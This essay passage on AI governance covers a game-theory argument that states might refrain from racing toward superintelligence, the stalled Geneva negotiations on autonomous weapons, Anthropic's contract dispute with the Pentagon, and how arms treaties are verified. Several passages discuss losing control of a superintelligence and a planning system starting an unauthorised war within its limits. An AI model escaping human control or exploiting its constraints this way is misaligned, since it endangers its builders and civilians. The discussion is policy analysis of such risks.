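A ban avoids the control problem for as long as it lasts. People would keep their present influence and gain time to look for a solution, but they would need to find one before they could safely lift the ban. Limits on training also do little to restrict how many robots a permitted system can command.

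### Whether self-interest would be enough

A treaty would require a much smaller change in people if governments had selfish reasons to sign it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments do have such reasons. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race China: that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

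If both assumptions are true, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers. A rival that expects to lose may attack its data centres before the project is finished, even at the risk of a wider war. If the project survives, its builders have to control a machine that can defeat any army, and the race will have left them little time for safety work. If they do control it, the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's courts and parliament, which might end its democracy.

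Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10 each | A 0, B 2 |
| **State A races** | A 2, B 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma, unlike the game between the two shipping companies, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

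With these numbers, A needs little trust in B. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 - *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore still make an agreement work.

The result depends heavily on how bad a state thinks winning the race would be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that B would too. If it were worth more than 10, A would race however much it trusted B, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government might value racing alone that highly if it expects its superintelligence to stay obedient and does not fear an attack on its data centres.

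Governments may also race even when they know the danger. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about national survival, and considers both outcomes equally bad, will go ahead. An agreement with inspections could reverse the decision by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 percent.

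Bostrom describes a similar choice in the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom thinks that if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ignition, which only ten more years of study could settle, the project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first.

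Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be easier for superintelligence than for most weapons. They cite research which found that arms control tends to fail when inspectors cannot check compliance without learning military secrets. This problem is most likely when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and both are widely used. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that whistleblowers, auditors and controls on the chips could provide further checks.

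Satellite monitoring of data centres is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Companies now train their strongest models for commercial customers, so a picture of a data centre does not show whether the next model will exceed acceptable limits. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips are doing, which could expose trade secrets. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing.

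They also doubt that a treaty could cover all AI, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and most of the economy will depend on it. They would leave autonomous military drones to separate agreements.

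## The attempt to keep human control of autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014. This is the only case in which they have negotiated for years over how much control people must keep over machines with physical capabilities. These weapons are far less capable than a superintelligence, and armies can build them to require a person's approval for every shot, but governments have still not agreed to make this a requirement.

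### What the person has to do

A person can have one of three roles once a weapon is in use. The roles differ most when the enemy cuts the radio link:

| Person's role | What the machine does alone | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | finds and tracks possible targets | it cannot attack |
| Can veto an attack | selects and attacks targets unless someone stops it | it attacks, and nobody can veto |
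| None after activation | selects and attacks targets | nothing changes |

Navies have long accepted the second role for guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that radar first detects 3 km away arrives in ten seconds, which is too little time to get a person's approval to fire.

An operator's formal role may give them little control in practice. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 partly to exclude cases like this, in which someone presses a button without knowing much about the target. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, adds that users must understand how the weapon works. The phrase has no generally agreed definition.

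Diplomats have moved towards a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether people always need direct control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether they can sometimes exercise control beforehand. A commander might do that by limiting where the weapon may search for targets, for how long, and which kinds of target it may attack.

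Limits on a drone's search area and time can matter a great deal. Suppose civilian lorries that a drone would mistake for army lorries appear at a rate of one per hour in every 100 square kilometres. A drone that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour will meet 0.02 of them on average, while one that searches 400 square kilometres for 12 hours will meet 48. Although both commanders set limits in advance, the first can predict much better what the drone will find.

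### Why jamming favours autonomy

Many of the attack drones used in Ukraine send video to a pilot by radio and receive commands the same way. A jammer near the target drowns out the commands with noise. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres away, and both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone, because in open air signal strength falls with the square of distance. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before the drone hits.

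Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that letting drones steer themselves raised the success rate of attacks from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit that needs ten hits would use about 67 drones without this ability and 13 with it. These wartime estimates could be well off, but an army short of drones and pilots would find even a much smaller gain hard to refuse.

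A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres may still be attacking a tank that its pilot chose. That is much less worrying than a drone that searches for tanks on its own. But the technical difference is small, since software that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it may also be able to find one.

There is less evidence that armies have taken this further step. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used attack drones programmed to strike without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Outsiders can rarely confirm such reports, because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

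Armies can keep control of their drones despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits range to the length of the spool. Armies have accepted those drawbacks because the drones hit their targets. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that keeping a person in control can be a military advantage if engineers can protect the link. The advantage will be smaller for swarms too large for anyone to steer, or for targets hundreds of kilometres away.

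### From informal meetings to a draft

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for different weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

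The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 percent. States do not decide independently, but a few determined opponents are enough to block a proposal.

The group agreed on 11 guiding principles and then stalled. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session at which the two countries objected even to references to human control. At the review conference in December 2021, Switzerland, speaking for 16 states including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said the group's latest results had "disappointed us deeply".

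The group's task changed slowly. The 2021 conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023, members asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which let states work on the contents of a treaty without promising to have one.

Support for negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's members, which is a majority.

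The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told a UN preparatory meeting. The report characterises the weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

Getting there required cuts to the text. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that in March the Belgian delegation had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others had the drafters remove references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had argued in August that those last four requirements helped put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Traceability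 would also have helped investigators determine whether a person had approved an attack.

According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair said the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, which makes it stricter than it looks. He also distinguished a system that attacks a particular formation soldiers have identified from one that is given a category of targets and chooses among them. A drone locked on to a tank its pilot selected would therefore fall outside the characterisation, while a drone sent to find any tank in a valley would fall within it. A drone that can do both would also fall within it.

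### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that on the first day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of one in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. That is a looser test than the one used for September's figure of 76, so the rise probably overstates how many states changed their minds.

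Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of the last night. He favours a treaty, and some of what he reports about closed meetings is hearsay, but other accounts agree on the result. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions", the words Guterres had used on Monday.

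Members therefore gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not decide whether the instrument will be binding or what it will prohibit, and any member can still block the result.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both views are defensible. The group now has to write an instrument, whereas before it only had to list what one might contain. But members used the same verb as in 2021, and the opponents of binding rules have given up almost nothing. On 24 November, Spoljaric took the ICRC's case to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also have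 vetoes (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

States that want a treaty could negotiate one in a forum that decides by vote rather than by consensus, such as the UN General Assembly. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there, although it only encouraged further exchanges. A treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined.

### The case against a binding treaty

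Opponents of a binding instrument argue that existing law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia made this argument in November, according to Jurist, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye, which also opposes a binding instrument, told the expert group that references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It wanted to allow functions that a person had authorised beforehand, such as navigation and self-protection.

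That is a reasonable objection to the strictest version of human control, which would rule out the navy's missile defences, but a weaker objection to having any new rule at all. The law of war mostly governs the effects of an attack, and two governments can both accept it yet disagree about whether a person must choose the target. Current law does not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the ICRC wants such a ban to settle the question.

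Opponents also argue that autonomy may save lives, because a machine does not panic or take revenge and need not shoot first to protect itself. People do make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after mistaking it for a fighter descending towards them. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

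Whether autonomous weapons reduce harm to civilians depends on how armies use them as well as how often the weapons err. If machines erred less often than people, requiring human control of every shot would lead to more deaths over the same number of attacks. But suppose people make a fatal mistake in 2 percent of attacks and machines in 1 percent. If autonomy lets an army carry out 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the number of fatal mistakes rises from 20 to 100. Machines that share software may also all make the same mistake on the same day. No government has published the data needed to determine the overall effect.

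### A supplier that wanted limits

While states were failing to agree on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, the US company Anthropic tried to secure some limits by contract. It sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it regards as a danger to military systems.

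Courts have disagreed about this. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

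The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has reason to agree, since it does not want a supplier to be able to change or restrain a weapon in the middle of a war. But the ability to correct a model after delivery is also one of the main safeguards against a model that turns out to be misaligned. The dispute illustrates Chin and colleagues' point that control always belongs to a particular party. The Pentagon sees Anthropic's control as interference, and the people targeted by the weapon have no say whichever of the two controls it.

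A supplier's refusal to sell is also a weak restraint while its rivals are willing to. The supplier is in the same position as the shipping company that keeps its oversight while its competitor drops it.

### What made earlier agreements checkable

Past arms agreements differ in how easily others could check compliance and in how much military advantage states gave up by complying:

| Agreement | What others could check | What states gave up | What happened |
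|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | sinkings, after the event | surprise, and the submarine's own safety | the main naval powers abandoned them in the Second World War |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | very little, since it has no inspectors | weapons of uncertain use in battle | the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | missiles, launchers and bases, on site | one class of missile | the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
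| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | declared stocks and chemical plants | weapons that trained troops can protect themselves against | members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | very little | very little | it has largely held |

The missile treaty worked for three decades largely because a missile is a large object that inspectors can count, and cutting one up is hard to fake. Autonomy, by contrast, is a property of software. If 5 percent of a large fleet of drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, but the owner could install the same software on every drone the next morning. Inspectors would also need to read the code, but Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require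 states to share source code or training data.

It may be easier to check what an army did with its drones than what the drones can do. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon keep a sealed record of an attack, including the operator's command. The state would keep the record secret but lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If investigators later questioned an attack, the state could give them the record to check against the fingerprint. This would not reveal an attack that a state never logged, but an army would have to explain why a publicly witnessed strike had no record. The scheme is a partial solution in principle, but the November mandate does not require anyone to pursue it.

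The submarine rules are the closest precedent, and a discouraging one. They allowed submarines but required them to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do so became an easy target, much as a drone that waits for permission over the radio is easy to jam. Violations were publicly known. The United States, which had helped write the rules, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

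The ban on anti-personnel landmines shows that states can agree to ban a weapon without the great powers. Campaigners and sympathetic governments took the issue out of the CCW and concluded a treaty in 1997. More than 160 states joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines. In 2025, five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same strain, since members would most want the weapons when they feared an attack.

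### From drones to more capable machines

Engineers know how to build a drone that will not fire without permission. The obstacle in Geneva is that some governments do not want to promise to use only such drones. The talks therefore support the claim that control may fail because of how states behave, in a case where the technical problem is comparatively easy. They are not evidence that people are unable to control a machine. Nor do they support the stronger claim that only a change in human nature would help, since most of the convention's members were ready to negotiate and would have started under a different voting rule.

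Governments might behave differently over superintelligence. An autonomous drone mostly endangers the enemy and nearby civilians, so the state that deploys it benefits while others bear most of the risk. A superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger its builders, so Katzke and Futerman think self-interest could bring states to an agreement. But the military advantage would be far greater, and states that will not accept the word "negotiate" for drones may also refuse to let inspectors into their data centres.

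More capable machines would also make human control depend more on limits that a commander sets beforehand, leaving the machine to act on its own within them. Diplomats increasingly rely on this kind of control. It can work with today's drones, because a drone confined to 4 square kilometres for half an hour can do only a few things there. A system that planned a whole campaign could stay within every boundary on the map and still start an unauthorised war, for instance by moving its forces in a way that an enemy mistook for preparations to attack.
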